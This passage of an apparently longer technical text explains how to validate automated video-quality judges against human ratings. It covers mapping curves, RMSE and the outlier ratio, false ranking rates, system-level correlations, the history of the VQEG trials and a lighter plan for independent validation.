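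Leakage is a more likely reason for such a large excess. The ceiling doesn't apply to clips whose votes were in the judge's training data, because a model can memorize votes along with their random errors. If a clip happened to get three generous raters, nobody could predict its score from the picture, so a judge that does predict it was probably trained on that score. The developer should check the training data for test clips, including any public collections used to train an earlier version of the model. Another possible cause is that a program replaced or smoothed some of the "human" scores. A judge can learn to imitate the program, whose scores are easier to predict than people's.

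## Comparing a judge's scores with human scores

When the panel has finished, the experimenter runs the judge on the same clips and compares the two sets of scores. Papers on generated video often report a single correlation, which depends on the clips as well as the judge. A judge can have a correlation of 0.85 on one set of clips and 0.55 on another while making errors of the same size on both. Users also can't work out from a correlation how often the judge will pick the worse of two clips.

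### Cleaning and mapping the scores

The ITU's P.1401 standard describes four main steps for the comparison. The experimenter cleans the data, maps the judge's scores to the human scale, calculates measures of agreement, and tests whether the differences between judges are statistically significant.

Cleaning removes clips that would distort the comparison, such as one that froze on the raters' screens or one that was in the judge's training data. The experimenter should write the rules for removing clips before looking at the judge's results, to avoid the temptation to find reasons to remove the clips on which the judge did worst.

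Mapping is necessary because a judge may score clips from 0 to 100, and the step from 80 to 90 may matter more to viewers than the step from 20 to 30. According to Pinson, VQEG settled on a cubic curve for this,

predicted MOS = a + b × s + c × s² + d × s³,

where s is the judge's score. A program chooses a, b, c and d to bring the predictions as close as possible to the mean opinion scores (MOS), on condition that the curve never falls as s rises. *A ParaBoost Stereoscopic Image Quality Assessment (PBSIQA) System* (2016) uses an S-shaped curve for the same purpose, which is to remove offsets and biases between the two scales without changing the rank order of the clips. Mapping therefore leaves Spearman correlation unchanged.

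The condition matters. Suppose a judge gives four clips scores of 10, 20, 30 and 100, and their MOS are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Without the condition, a cubic curve can pass through all four points exactly, but between 30 and 100 it rises above the top of the human scale and comes down again. It predicts a MOS of 6.0 for a clip that the judge scores at 80.

A flexible curve also inflates the judge's correlation with human scores when there are few points to fit. If the scores were random, an unrestricted cubic would typically produce a correlation of nearly 0.5 when fitted to 14 points, but only about 0.1 with 300 points. Mapping therefore suits a test with hundreds of clips much better than a comparison of a dozen system averages. It is safer to fit the curve on half of the clips and calculate the results on the other half.

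People who use the judge later will see its raw scores, so the correlation before mapping matters to them. *Comprehensive Performance Analysis of Objective Quality Metrics for Digital Holography* (2020) gives the Pearson correlation both before and after mapping. Reporting both takes no extra work and shows how much the mapping curve helped.

### Error, outliers and correlation

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the typical distance between the predictions and the human scores:

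RMSE = √(average of (predicted MOS − MOS)²).

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is in grades, so it is easy to interpret, but it can hide rare large errors. A judge that is off by 0.32 grades on every clip has an RMSE of 0.32. A judge that is off by 0.1 on 99 clips and by three grades on one clip has about the same RMSE.

The outlier ratio is meant to catch such misses. It is the share of clips for which the judge's error is too large to be explained by the panel's uncertainty, which usually means that the prediction falls outside the 95% confidence interval of the MOS. The ratio does not show how far outside the prediction falls, and it depends heavily on panel size.

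A hypothetical judge, J, gives scores that equal the clips' true quality plus a random error with a variance of 0.15, so its typical error is about 0.39 of a grade. Raters' votes for a clip have a variance of 0.72. With 24 raters, the confidence interval is ±0.34 and, if the errors follow a bell curve, about 42% of J's predictions are outliers. With six raters, the interval widens to ±0.68 and the outlier ratio falls to about 19%. J is no more accurate than before, but the smaller panel's scores are too imprecise to reveal as many of its errors.

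Pearson correlation has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how much the clips differ in quality. Let Var(Y) be the variance of the clips' true quality. J's scores have a variance of Var(Y) + 0.15. The MOS from 24 raters have a variance of Var(Y) + 0.72/24, or Var(Y) + 0.03. Only true quality is common to both, so the expected correlation is

Var(Y) / √((Var(Y) + 0.15) × (Var(Y) + 0.03)).

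The table applies this to a varied set of clips and a set of similar ones.

| | Varied clips | Similar clips |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true quality | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| J's Pearson correlation with the MOS | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| J's RMSE before mapping | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| J's RMSE after fitting a straight line | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| RMSE from giving every clip the average MOS | 0.73 | 0.36 |

J is the same judge in both cases, though most readers would call the first correlation good and the second poor. The correlation ceiling also falls, from 0.97 to 0.88, but J's correlation drops mostly because its errors are now large compared with the real differences between clips. Adding some terrible clips from an old generator, which any judge can recognize, could raise the correlation again. Two correlations are therefore comparable only if they come from the same clips, or at least from sets with a similar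 spread of human scores.

RMSE also depends on the range of the human scores, as the last two rows show. After mapping, J's error is smaller on the similar clips, even though its correlation is worse there. The scores of similar clips are easy to guess, and giving every one of them the average score produces an error of only 0.36, which is lower than the error of J's unmapped scores. An RMSE is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the standard deviation of the human scores.

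### Forgiving small misses

If the panel's score is 3.6 ± 0.3, we can't tell whether a prediction of 3.8 is wrong. P.1401 therefore includes the epsilon-insensitive RMSE (RMSE*), a variant of RMSE that counts only the part of an error that lies beyond the confidence interval.

For example, suppose a judge's scores for four clips differ from the human scores by 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, and each clip's confidence interval is ±0.3. RMSE* counts errors of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.7. The ordinary RMSE is 0.59 and RMSE* is 0.36.

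RMSE* is fairer to the judge, but it understates the judge's error when the panel is imprecise. With four raters, a typical interval can exceed a whole grade, so RMSE* may be close to zero for a judge that is nearly useless. RMSE* can also hide bias between generators. If the interval is ±0.3 and a judge scores every clip from generator A 0.25 too high and every clip from generator B 0.25 too low, RMSE* is zero even though the judge favors A by half a grade.

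### Is one judge better than another?

The difference between two judges' correlations may be due to chance. As *Perceived Audiovisual Quality Modelling based on Decison Trees* (2018) describes, P.1401 recommends a test based on Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

where r is a correlation. The transformation stretches the scale near 1, and with n clips z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3).

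Suppose two judges have correlations of 0.80 and 0.75 on 200 clips. Their z values are 1.10 and 0.97, a difference of about 0.126. The standard error of the difference is √(2/197), or 0.101, so the difference is 1.25 standard errors. It would have to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 95% level, which would take about 490 clips with the same correlations.

This calculation treats the two correlations as if they came from separate sets of clips. When both judges score the same clips, they often make similar mistakes, and the test then misses some real differences. A bootstrap handles this better. The experimenter draws 200 clips at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates both correlations. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often the first judge has the higher correlation. If several clips come from the same prompt, they are not independent,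 so it is safer to draw prompts at random and include all the clips from each.

Comparing many judges makes some look better than others by chance, just as comparing many pairs of clips does. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Ten judges form 45 pairs, so the threshold falls to about 0.1%. P.1401 covers multiple comparisons and also gives guidance on each judge's worst cases, which matter because an average over five studies can look acceptable even if the judge failed completely in one of them.

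### Krasula's tests on pairs of clips

*On the accuracy of objective image and video quality models* (Krasula, Fliegel and colleagues, 2016) argues that the standard measures ignore the uncertainty in human scores, depend on the range of quality in the test clips, and require a mapping from the judge's scores to human scores that users of the judge won't have. It proposes testing the judge on pairs of clips instead.

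The experimenter first divides the pairs into two groups. A pair is "different" if the panel found one clip significantly better, and "similar" if it did not. Two tests follow:

1. Does the judge give a larger score difference to the different pairs than to the similar ones? The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen different pair has a larger gap in the judge's scores than a randomly chosen similar pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.
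2. For the different pairs only, how often does the judge give the higher score to the better clip?

Suppose there are three different pairs and two similar ones. In the different pairs, the judge scores the better clip 20 points higher in the first, 12 points higher in the second and 5 points lower in the third. Its gaps on the similar pairs are 8 and 3 points. Matching each different pair with each similar one makes six comparisons, and the different pair has the larger gap in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83. On the second test, the judge picks the better clip in two of the three different pairs.

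The tests need no mapping because they use only the differences between the judge's own scores. *Quality Assessment of DIBR-synthesized views* (2019) notes another advantage, which is that experimenters can pool pairs from several datasets. Both clips in a pair should come from the same study, so that shifts between studies don't affect the results. The tests can also use data from pair comparisons, whereas the standard measures suit only scores like the MOS, a limitation Krasula lists in *Quality Assessment of Post-Processed Images* (2016).

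The labels still depend on the panel. With few raters, many pairs are labelled similar only because the panel could not separate them, and a judge that separates them correctly scores worse on the first test. The second test becomes easy if most of the different pairs consist of one excellent clip and one very poor one. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (2025) observes that these tests also do not explain why a judge fails, and it examines causes directly, for example by testing how metrics respond to flicker.

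### How often the judge picks the worse clip

Pinson argues that P.1401 serves standards bodies, which need to assess a metric's accuracy, better than it serves companies. A company has to choose between a metric, a formal panel and a few engineers looking at a screen, and wants to know how often each will be wrong.

Pinson's main measure for this comparison is false ranking, which occurs when the judge scores clip A higher than clip B although a formal panel found A significantly worse. If the panel found no significant difference, Pinson calls the judge's preference a false distinction. Any difference in the judge's scores counts as a preference, however small.

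To find out how well a few people can judge video quality, Pinson simulated informal tests with data from VQEG's first trial. In each simulation, 24 raters from three laboratories were the formal panel, and between one and 12 raters from a fourth were the informal group. The informal group's average score was used to decide which clip was better.

| People in the informal group | Typical false ranking |
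|---|---|
| 1 | 10% to 13% |
| 2 | 8% to 10% |
| 3 | 6% to 8% |

Results varied a lot, and the worst case for one person was about 30%. On the hardest dataset, where clip quality ranged only from excellent to between good and fair, one person picked the significantly worse clip in about 12% of pairs. The formal panel supported 36% of that person's choices and found no significant difference in the remaining half or so. Two formal panels contradict each other in only about 0.15% of pairs.

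These figures let Pinson express a metric's error rate as a number of people. A metric with a 9% false ranking rate has about the same error rate as two people. The scale stops at nine people because nine and 12 people have almost the same error rate. Pinson applied the scale to eight metrics from VQEG's 13-dataset multimedia trial, reported in 2008. Two of the metrics, with false ranking rates of 19% and 22%, did worse than one person.

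Comparing a metric's errors with one person's gives buyers a standard they can understand. Pinson (2025), in *New Statistical Methods*, writes that every ITU discussion about adopting metrics raises the question "How good is good enough?", which correlation, RMSE and outlier ratio do not settle. In practice, experts compare a new metric with PSNR, although they agree that this baseline is hard to justify. Pinson suggests, as an example, that a no-reference metric might be good enough if it makes no more errors than one person. Unlike PSNR, this standard also works for text-to-video.

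The false ranking rate depends less on the range of quality than correlation does. If true quality and all the errors are normally distributed, and a gap of more than 0.5 between two clips' MOS counts as significant, judge J has a false ranking rate of about 4% on the varied clips and 5% on the similar ones. Both rates are lower than the typical rate for three people, so they describe J more consistently than its correlations, which are 0.85 on the varied clips and 0.55 on the similar ones.

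The false ranking rate can still mislead when the panel finds few significant differences. A coin toss picks the wrong clip in half of the pairs that the panel separates. In this example the panel separates 63% of the varied pairs but only 33% of the similar ones, so the coin's false ranking rate is 31% on the first set and 16% on the second. A small panel lowers the rate further because it separates fewer pairs. Anyone who reports false ranking should also report the share of pairs that the panel separated.

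Pinson leaves out tied scores because a metric that calculates many decimal places almost never gives two clips the same score, but a vision-language model that answers with a whole number from 1 to 5 will often produce ties. If the experimenter drops them, a judge that gives a 4 to both clips in every difficult pair will appear to make very few mistakes, so the experimenter should report the share of ties alongside the error rate.

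### When a difference is too small to trust

If a judge scores two clips at 71 and 70, the difference is little reason to prefer the first. Engineers have long wanted to know how large a difference must be to be meaningful. ITU (2004) recognized that even after it adopted a video metric, users would need an estimate of the metric's "resolving power". An early method of calculating resolving power did not catch on, because its thresholds were so large that even the best metric seemed to have little practical value. Pinson blames the method's design, which applied a less sensitive test to the metric than to the human panel, depended on the quirks of one dataset and assumed that the panel was perfect.

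Pinson's replacement compares a metric's errors with the disagreements between two laboratories. When two laboratories run the same test properly, they contradict each other on at most 1% of pairs, and on at most 31% only one of them finds a significant difference. Half of that 31% corresponds to a metric finding a difference that the panel did not. Pinson therefore allows a metric a combined rate of false ranking and false distinction of up to 16.5% (1% + 15.5%).

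The experimenter then looks for the smallest score difference that meets this limit. In this invented example, the judge's scale runs from 0 to 100:

| Differences treated as ties | Combined error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Below 5 points | 25% |
| Below 10 points | 16.5% |
| Below 15 points | 10% |

Users of this judge should ignore any difference of less than 10 points between two clips.

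A poor judge could meet the limit by calling nearly every pair a tie, so Pinson adds a check on how often the judge and the panel agree. It is

√(share of pairs that both rank the same way) + 1.2 × (share that both call a tie),

and the result must be at least 0.91. Two laboratories that rank 63% of pairs the same way and agree on ties in 17%, the averages for tests with a wide range of quality, score about 1.0. A judge with 40% and 15% scores 0.81 and fails. Its verdicts on differences of 10 points or more may be usable, but it declares too many ties to replace a panel.

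Pinson warns against using these measures to decide which of two metrics is more accurate, because the smallest trustworthy difference depends on how a metric spreads its scores, and a tiny change in false ranking can change a result from "two people" to "three". The measures apply to individual clips, and Pinson has not extended them to averages over a system's clips, which most rankings of video generators use.

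### Agreement on clips and on systems

*MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports both levels of agreement. The benchmark tests whether generators can follow a multi-shot script, including when to cut and which transition to use. It has 11 automatic measures, some of which rely on a vision-language model. Five people rated a total of 780 videos from 14 systems, with 218 videos for each of the benchmark's four dimensions. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings for four of the measures.

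| Measure | Over single videos | Over 14 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Cut timing | 0.817 | 0.977 |
| Background consistency | 0.394 | 0.847 |
| Physical plausibility | 0.305 | 0.662 |
| Perceptual score (blur and technical flaws) | 0.397 | 0.305 |

Ten of the 11 measures agreed better with human scores over systems than over individual videos, as one would expect if much of the error is random and averages out. The background measure, for example, could help rank generators but would be a poor way to choose the better of two videos. Agreement fell only for the perceptual score, from 0.397 to 0.305. Its errors may consistently favor the same systems, but with only 14 systems the drop could easily be chance.

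Huang and colleagues also had three people compare videos made from the same script, for 540 pairs, and say which was better overall. Ranking the systems by these choices gave a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark's final ranking. Every rater was a computer-vision researcher, so the result is weak evidence of how ordinary viewers would judge the videos.

Huang and colleagues tested how much the choice of vision-language model mattered by replacing it with one from another family. The two final rankings had a correlation of 0.996, but only four of the 11 measures use that model for their scores, so most of the final score could not change. For those four measures, the correlations between the two rankings ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. The scores of single videos depended more on the model than the rankings did, especially for physical plausibility.

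### How much a few systems can show

The number of systems limits the precision of a system-level correlation, however many clips each system has. For a correlation of 0.9 over nine systems, Fisher's transformation gives a z of 1.47 with a standard error of 1/√6, or 0.41. The approximate 95% interval for z runs from 0.67 to 2.27, which corresponds to correlations from 0.59 to 0.98.

| Number of systems | Approximate interval for a correlation of 0.9 |
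|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| 14 | 0.71 to 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 0.95 |

By the same calculation, the 0.87 for MSBench has an interval of about 0.63 to 0.96.

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) introduces VBVR-Bench, which tests whether generators can solve visual problems. In one task, a colored dot has to move through a maze, collect a key and reach the door of the same color. Fixed rules score the video, with 35% of the marks for collecting the key and 10% for doing things in the right order. For nine models, the researchers compared how often people preferred each model's videos with how often the rules scored those videos higher. The Spearman correlations between the two were above 0.9.

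This is good evidence that the rules put the models in roughly the right order, but a value just above 0.9 is still compatible with a true correlation of 0.6. The agreement is also partly due to the tasks, most of which have one correct answer, so it gives little reason to expect the same agreement from a judge of beauty or natural movement.

Comparing only four systems shows little about whether a judge agrees with people. Four systems have only 24 possible orders, so a judge that ranks them at random has a one in 24 chance of matching the human order exactly and a one in six chance of reaching a Spearman correlation of at least 0.8. *JAVEDIT* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods of editing video and sound together. Five people judged pairs of edits of 60 source videos, and six automatic metrics had Spearman correlations with human preference of 0.80 to 0.94. If six metrics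 ranked the methods at random and independently, there would be a 23% chance that at least one matched the human order exactly.

The value of 0.94 is also odd because Spearman correlation for four systems without ties can only be 1, 0.8, 0.6 and so on in steps of 0.2. The 0.94 must therefore come from some other calculation, perhaps an average over several rankings. Papers should state what they averaged, because 60 rankings of four systems contain more information than one ranking but still involve only four systems.

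### Agreement within one generator

Even a correlation over single clips may mostly reflect differences between generators. Suppose half the clips come from a weak generator with an average MOS of 2 and half from a strong one with an average of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. A judge that gives every clip from the weak generator one score and every clip from the strong generator a higher one would have a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with the MOS, but would be useless for choosing the best of ten clips from one generator.

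To check for this, the experimenter subtracts each generator's average from both sets of scores and recalculates the correlation. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *REVI* for a judge of short videos that retell novels and stories. The judge was the vision-language model Gemini 3.7 Flash. Three people rated 42 videos, made by seven methods from six source texts.

| | Pearson correlation over all videos | Within methods | Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) |
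|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the story | 0.831 | 0.614 | 0.462 |
| Pacing | 0.881 | 0.688 | 0.535 |
| Match between narration and pictures | 0.899 | 0.694 | 0.624 |

The correlations fall by about 0.2 but remain well above zero, so the judge's scores reflect more than which method made each video. The range effect probably causes part of the fall here too, since videos from one method differ less than videos from seven. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The raters' agreement on faithfulness was therefore only moderate, which limits what we can conclude from comparing the judge with them.

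Because seven videos of the same story are not independent observations, Wu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling the source texts, keeping all seven videos of each text together. They also reported no p-values calculated as if the videos were independent. They describe the faithfulness results as "limited human corroboration" of the automatic scores, and add that the judge and individual raters are not interchangeable.

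Wu and colleagues' intervals should still be read with caution. The interval for faithfulness within methods is wide, from 0.40 to 0.79, but the one over all videos is only 0.82 to 0.85. They resampled two texts at each of three levels of difficulty. Two texts allow only three different samples at each level, so there are 27 possible samples in all, however many times the program resamples. The narrow interval also leaves out the uncertainty from choosing these seven methods. Treating the 42 videos as independent would give about 0.71 to 0.91, and the real uncertainty is unlikely to be smaller than that.

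An experimenter can also divide the clips in other ways. *Assessing objective quality metrics for JPEG and MPEG point cloud coding* (2024), a study of compressed three-dimensional scenes, calculates correlations separately for each codec and each scene. For generated video, the equivalent would be to calculate them separately for each generator and each type of prompt.

### What to report

About the data:

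- the number of clips, prompts, systems and raters per clip
- the mean and standard deviation of the human scores, and the correlation ceiling
- the rules for removing clips, when the experimenter wrote them and how many clips they removed
- who chose the clips and ran the judge

About agreement on clips:

- Pearson and Spearman correlations with confidence intervals, before and after any mapping
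- the mapping curve, and which clips the experimenter used to fit it
- RMSE, beside the error from giving every clip the average human score
- the outlier ratio or RMSE*, with the typical width of the panel's confidence intervals
- the correlation within each generator, or after subtracting each generator's average

About decisions:

- the false ranking rate, the share of pairs that the panel separated and the share that the judge tied
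- the smallest score difference that users should trust
- for a claim that one judge beats another, a significance test on the same clips and the number of judges compared

About agreement on systems:

- the correlation over systems, labeled as such, with an interval based on the number of systems
- a plot or table of every system's human and automatic averages, so that readers can see which ones the judge favors

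## Running an independent validation

The team that builds a judge of generated video usually also chooses the clips, recruits the raters and picks the statistics for checking it. The team can bias each of these choices toward its own judge, often unintentionally. The Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG) designed its trials to prevent most of this bias. The trials were slow and the first did not identify a best model, but a developer can copy much of the procedure with a fraction of the effort.

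### Models first, clips later

VQEG called the programs it tested models. Its plan for the first trial, VQEG's *Evaluation of new methods for objective testing of video quality* (1998), set a strict order of events:

1. The teams had until 7 August 1998 to get their models running at an independent laboratory.
2. They received the test clips only after 25 September.
3. Each team ran its own model on every clip and had to send in the scores by 11 December.
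4. The independent laboratories reran the copies they already held on a secret random sample of the clips. The scores had to match to within 0.1%.

Independent laboratories chose the source clips and codec settings, and kept both secret until teams had submitted their models. Teams therefore couldn't tune their models to the test, and any team that changed its model afterwards risked failing the recheck. The plan also specified four statistics in advance (two Pearson correlations, a Spearman correlation and the outlier ratio), so nobody could pick the most flattering measure after seeing the results.

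The separation between model makers and testers was incomplete. VQEG's whole membership, including the model makers, agreed on the list of systems, so the makers knew roughly what kinds of damage to expect. Tektronix, which had built one of the models with Sarnoff, had the job of aligning the processed clips with their originals. It could do this only after all the models had been submitted, and its method was open to inspection. VQEG approves its test plans by consensus among all participants. This gives makers some influence over how hard the test is, but a maker who has agreed to the rules can't easily dismiss a bad result.

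### Nine models and a simple formula

In the first trial, eight laboratories collected 26,715 votes from 297 viewers. The test clips were made by passing 20 source clips through 16 systems, which ranged from worn analog tape to heavy digital compression. Ten teams submitted models, but VQEG reported results for only nine. The tenth model, from a German university institute, did not need the original clip for comparison and measured only the damage typical of MPEG compression. Its makers ran it only on the eight systems they considered suitable. VQEG left it out because every model had to score every clip, a rule that kept teams from choosing the conditions in which their models did best.

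On three of the four statistics, eight of the nine models were statistically equal to one another and to PSNR, the plain pixel-error formula. The outlier ratio grouped them slightly differently, so VQEG reported "seven or eight" equivalent models. VQEG recommended none of them and concluded that no model in the trial could replace a panel of viewers.

VQEG added PSNR to the trial at a meeting in September 1999, a year after the teams had submitted their models. The comparison showed that elaborate simulations of human vision were not measurably more accurate than PSNR, a one-line formula. Without that comparison, readers would have seen eight models of similar accuracy and might have thought any of them good enough.

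VQEG also replaced one of the four planned statistics, a correlation with individual viewers' scores. This was meant to allow for viewers agreeing more about some clips than others, but closer examination showed that it would not, so VQEG switched to a weighted correlation. Changing a statistic late is risky because people can choose the version they prefer. Here the change did no visible harm, since the new statistic grouped the models exactly as the two unchanged correlations did.

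VQEG suggested that PSNR did so well because careful alignment of the clips had removed one of its main weaknesses, and because a single viewing distance gave no advantage to models that can adjust for distance. In a later summary, *Full Reference Television Phase I (FRTV-I)*, VQEG attributed the result to the narrow range of quality. The range was narrow partly because VQEG had split the systems into a high-quality test and a low-quality test, a sensible precaution given how much they differed.

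Several makers replied that they had already fixed their models. KPN Research and Swisscom had trained their model almost entirely on video in the European 50 Hz format, and it did much worse on 60 Hz video. They reported that a simple retraining raised its correlation on the 60 Hz clips to about the level of the 50 Hz clips. But by then the makers had the trial's scores, and fitting known scores is much easier than predicting unknown ones. VQEG warns against comparing models trained on the released clips with models that teams submitted before seeing them. The same warning applies to judges of generated video that have trained on public ratings.

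### The second trial

For its second trial, which ran from 2001 to 2003, VQEG narrowed the scope to digitally compressed television but made each test cover a wide range of quality. The models now had to align the clips themselves, because standards bodies wanted a complete product. Three laboratories did the human testing, one for 625-line video and two for 525-line video. Of the ten teams that showed interest, eight began and six finished.

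The table gives the Pearson correlations that VQEG reported, after fitting a curve to each model's scores.

| Model | 525-line test | 625-line test |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA | 0.938 | 0.886 |
| British Telecom | 0.937 | 0.779 |
| Yonsei University | 0.857 | 0.870 |
| CPqD | 0.835 | 0.898 |
| PSNR | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| NASA | 0.759 | 0.884 |
| Chiba University | 0.681 | 0.703 |

The best models now beat PSNR in both tests, and VQEG's *Full Reference Television Phase II (FRTV-II)* records that the ITU standardized four full-reference models as a result. The two columns also show that relying on a single test is dangerous. British Telecom's model was practically tied for first on 525-line video but came fifth of six on 625-line video. NASA's model did worse than PSNR in one test but was among the leaders in the other.

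Three teams calculated the baseline, PSNR, each using its own software to align the clips. On the 525-line video, their versions had correlations of 0.61, 0.70 and 0.79 with the viewers' scores before any curve fitting. The ITU later standardized an exact procedure for calculating PSNR. Anyone who chooses a baseline for a new judge should likewise settle on its exact code in advance, because a carelessly implemented baseline is easy to beat.

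VQEG amended the statistics again. The software could not reliably fit the five-parameter curve in the plan, so the analysts tried four parameters and settled on three. The plan also had no test of whether one model was significantly better than another. The analysts found no significant differences among the six models using a formula from the first trial, but then found some using an F-test, which compares the sizes of the models' errors.

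The first formula was at fault, so adding a more sensitive test after a disappointing result is less suspicious here than it would normally be. VQEG used the number of viewers as the sample size when it should have used the number of clips, which was 63 or 64. It also compared the correlations without the Fisher transformation the test requires. With both mistakes corrected, the best model in each test leads PSNR by about three standard errors, so the F-test's main finding holds.

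### Models without an original

Full-reference models tied with PSNR in 2000 and became an international standard in 2004. No-reference models did not make similar progress in VQEG's trials.

| Trial | Final report | Models that used the original | No-reference models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television, first trial | 2000 | None became standards | No results |
| Television, second trial | 2003 | Four became standards | All withdrawn |
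| Multimedia | 2008 | Some became standards | Tested, but too inaccurate |
| Reduced-reference and no-reference television | 2009 | Some became standards | All withdrawn |
| High-definition television | 2010 | Two became standards | All withdrawn |

Only the multimedia trial, which covered the small pictures then common on computers and phones, reached a conclusion about no-reference models, which was negative according to VQEG's *Multimedia Phase I*. VQEG's *Reduced Reference and No Reference Television (RRNR-TV)* records that all the no-reference models in the television trial were withdrawn but doesn't give the reasons, so they might have been terrible, mediocre or unfinished. Anyone organizing a trial for judges of generated video should decide beforehand whether teams may withdraw after seeing the clips. If they may, the published results will probably make the field look better than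 it is.

Most judges of generated video also lack an original for comparison. The old models had to detect a few known kinds of damage, such as blocks and blur, but these judges must also detect physically impossible events, such as a cup passing through a table.

Automated judges have improved greatly since 2010. Engineers designed most of the old models around particular kinds of damage, whereas a modern network can learn from thousands of rated clips. Some learned no-reference models now closely follow viewers' scores for compressed video. Standards have begun to catch up. South Korea submitted *AI-based no-reference (NR) video quality measurement methods* (2024) to the ITU's broadcasting arm. In June 2026, the ITU's study group on quality agreed to three new standards for no-reference models of full high-definition video, according to the ITU's *Executive Summary, SG12, June 2026* (2026).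 One of them, J.344, came into force in July.

Two of the documents that ITU (2026) lists for that meeting show how much the subject has changed. In one, Google proposed including UVQ, its neural network for scoring video. In the other, China's industry ministry submitted a draft annex for a no-reference model "to replace one human viewer". That goal resembles Pinson's proposal to express a metric's error rate as a number of people.

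The new standards weaken the argument that a no-reference judge can't work. They are still poor evidence for any particular judge of generated video, because the two that name the flaws they cover deal with damage from compression and cameras, not with errors in content such as a dog with five legs.

### Half the data for training, half for the test

The ITU and VQEG followed a later pattern in their competition for P.1204, a series of standards for predicting the quality of streamed video up to 4K. SIGMM Records' *Finalization of Recommendation Series P.1204, a Multi-Model Video Quality Evaluation Standard* describes 26 human tests of about 5,000 clips, with at least 24 raters in each test. Competitors used 13 of the tests for training and 13 for validation. The criterion for winning was root-mean-square error.

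In the first trial, KPN and Swisscom's model did badly on 60 Hz video, and the cause could have been its method or its training clips. If all teams can train on the same 13 tests, differences in their results are more likely to come from their methods. Sharing training data also helps small teams that can't afford to collect ratings.

The competition had five categories, based on what information a model could use. Three produced standards in 2020. SIGMM Records reports that the winners in the other two could not reach a consensus. VQEG's *AVHD-AS / P.NATS Phase II* explains that the plan was to validate the models and then merge the best ones into a single model per category, and that the trouble came during merging. A developer who only wants to know whether a judge works can stop after validation.

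The two missing standards followed later, and their results again show how much a model's accuracy depends on the test clips. P.1204.1 predicts quality from only the codec, resolution, frame rate and bitrate. Its Pearson correlation with viewers' ratings was 0.92 on one set of game streams and 0.59 on another set of game footage, which had just six source clips. Because P.1204.1 doesn't analyze the picture itself, it gives a calm scene and a frantic one the same score if their settings match, which may explain much of the difference. P.1204.2 also uses the size of each compressed frame, which gives some indication of how complicated the scene is, and its correlation on the second set was 0.87.

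### When one team does everything

Research on generated video rarely separates these roles. MSBench is typical. Huang and colleagues designed its 11 measures, assembled the test videos and also organized the human ratings used to check the measures. Nothing suggests that they did any of this unfairly, but a team can get inflated results without doing anything that feels like cheating.

Suppose a team tries 20 versions of its judge, with different questions and frame rates, on the same 200 rated clips. All 20 have a true correlation of 0.60 with viewers' ratings, and their chance errors are independent. The highest measured correlation will typically be about 0.68, or about 0.75 with only 50 clips. Real versions of one judge make similar mistakes, so the apparent gain would be smaller, but it would still disappear on new clips.

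The choice of clips has a similar effect. A team that has spent months teaching its judge to detect flicker will naturally think of prompts that produce flicker. Its validation will then show that the judge is good at detecting flicker, but not whether it can detect the other problems users will have.

Developers can reasonably reply that formal trials are too slow for them. The first VQEG trial took nearly two years from model submission to the report's approval in June 2000. By then several developers had newer versions, and NASA's model had gone from version 1.08b to 2.03. Today a judge may depend on a vision-language model that its provider replaces within months. The generators change as well, so a judge that worked on last year's clips may miss the subtler faults in this year's.

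Much of the delay came from work a developer doesn't need to do, such as negotiating a plan among dozens of organizations, coordinating eight laboratories and drafting a standard. Collecting ratings can be quick. Naderi and Cutler repeated a laboratory test with an online crowd on five separate days. The ratings can also be reused, so once a secret set of rated clips exists, checking a new version of the judge takes only as long as running it on those clips. The speed of change is therefore a weak argument against an outside check, though a good one against a two-year trial.

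### A lighter trial

A small independent validation needs someone outside the development team, perhaps a university laboratory or another company, to hold the clips and run the panel. It could go as follows.

1. **Write the plan.** The developer and the outsider agree on what the judge is for, which statistics to report, what result counts as a pass and how to handle failed runs. They date the plan and publish it with the results. If they have to change it later, they report the original analysis beside the new one.

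2. **Freeze the judge.** The developer hands over everything that affects a score, including the model's weights, the question and the rule for sampling frames. A hash, which is a short code calculated from a file, will reveal any later change. If the judge runs on a provider's servers, the developer can't hand over the weights, so the outsider should record the exact version and run all the clips within a few days.

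3. **Make new clips.** After the freeze, the outsider writes the prompts and generates the clips. At least one generator should be new to the developer. Ten generators and 30 prompts give 300 clips.

4. **Collect the ratings.** If 24 people each grade all 300 clips by absolute category rating, at 23 seconds per clip, the work takes 46 hours in total, or just under two hours per person in four sessions. The developer has no part in recruiting, instructing or screening the raters.

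5. **Run the judge and the baselines.** The outsider runs them, or lets the developer do it and rechecks a random fifth of the scores, as VQEG planned to. All the scores must be in before the developer sees any human ratings.

6. **Publish the result,** including a failure or a withdrawal.

PSNR can't serve as the baseline for text-to-video, but a formula that measures only sharpness can, and so can a ranking of the generators by release date, which assumes that newer ones are better. If an elaborate judge can't rank ten generators better than their release dates do, its high correlation over systems means little. For a judge built on a vision-language model, a useful baseline is the same model given only a one-line request for a score from 1 to 5. Comparing the two shows whether the judge's elaborate instructions help.

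Keeping the clips secret is harder than it was in 1998. If the judge runs on someone else's servers, the outsider has to send every clip to the provider, which may keep it. Repeated use also leaks information, since a developer who submits 20 versions and learns each score can choose the best. The outsider can reduce both problems by saving half the clips for later, limiting the number of attempts, and adding clips from new generators each year. VQEG similarly kept one of the six datasets in its high-definition trial private.

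A lighter trial offers less protection. A single panel cannot show whether another laboratory would have reached the same result, and an outsider who hopes for repeat business from the developer is not fully independent. Even so, the trial is much stronger evidence than a correlation from clips the developer chose.

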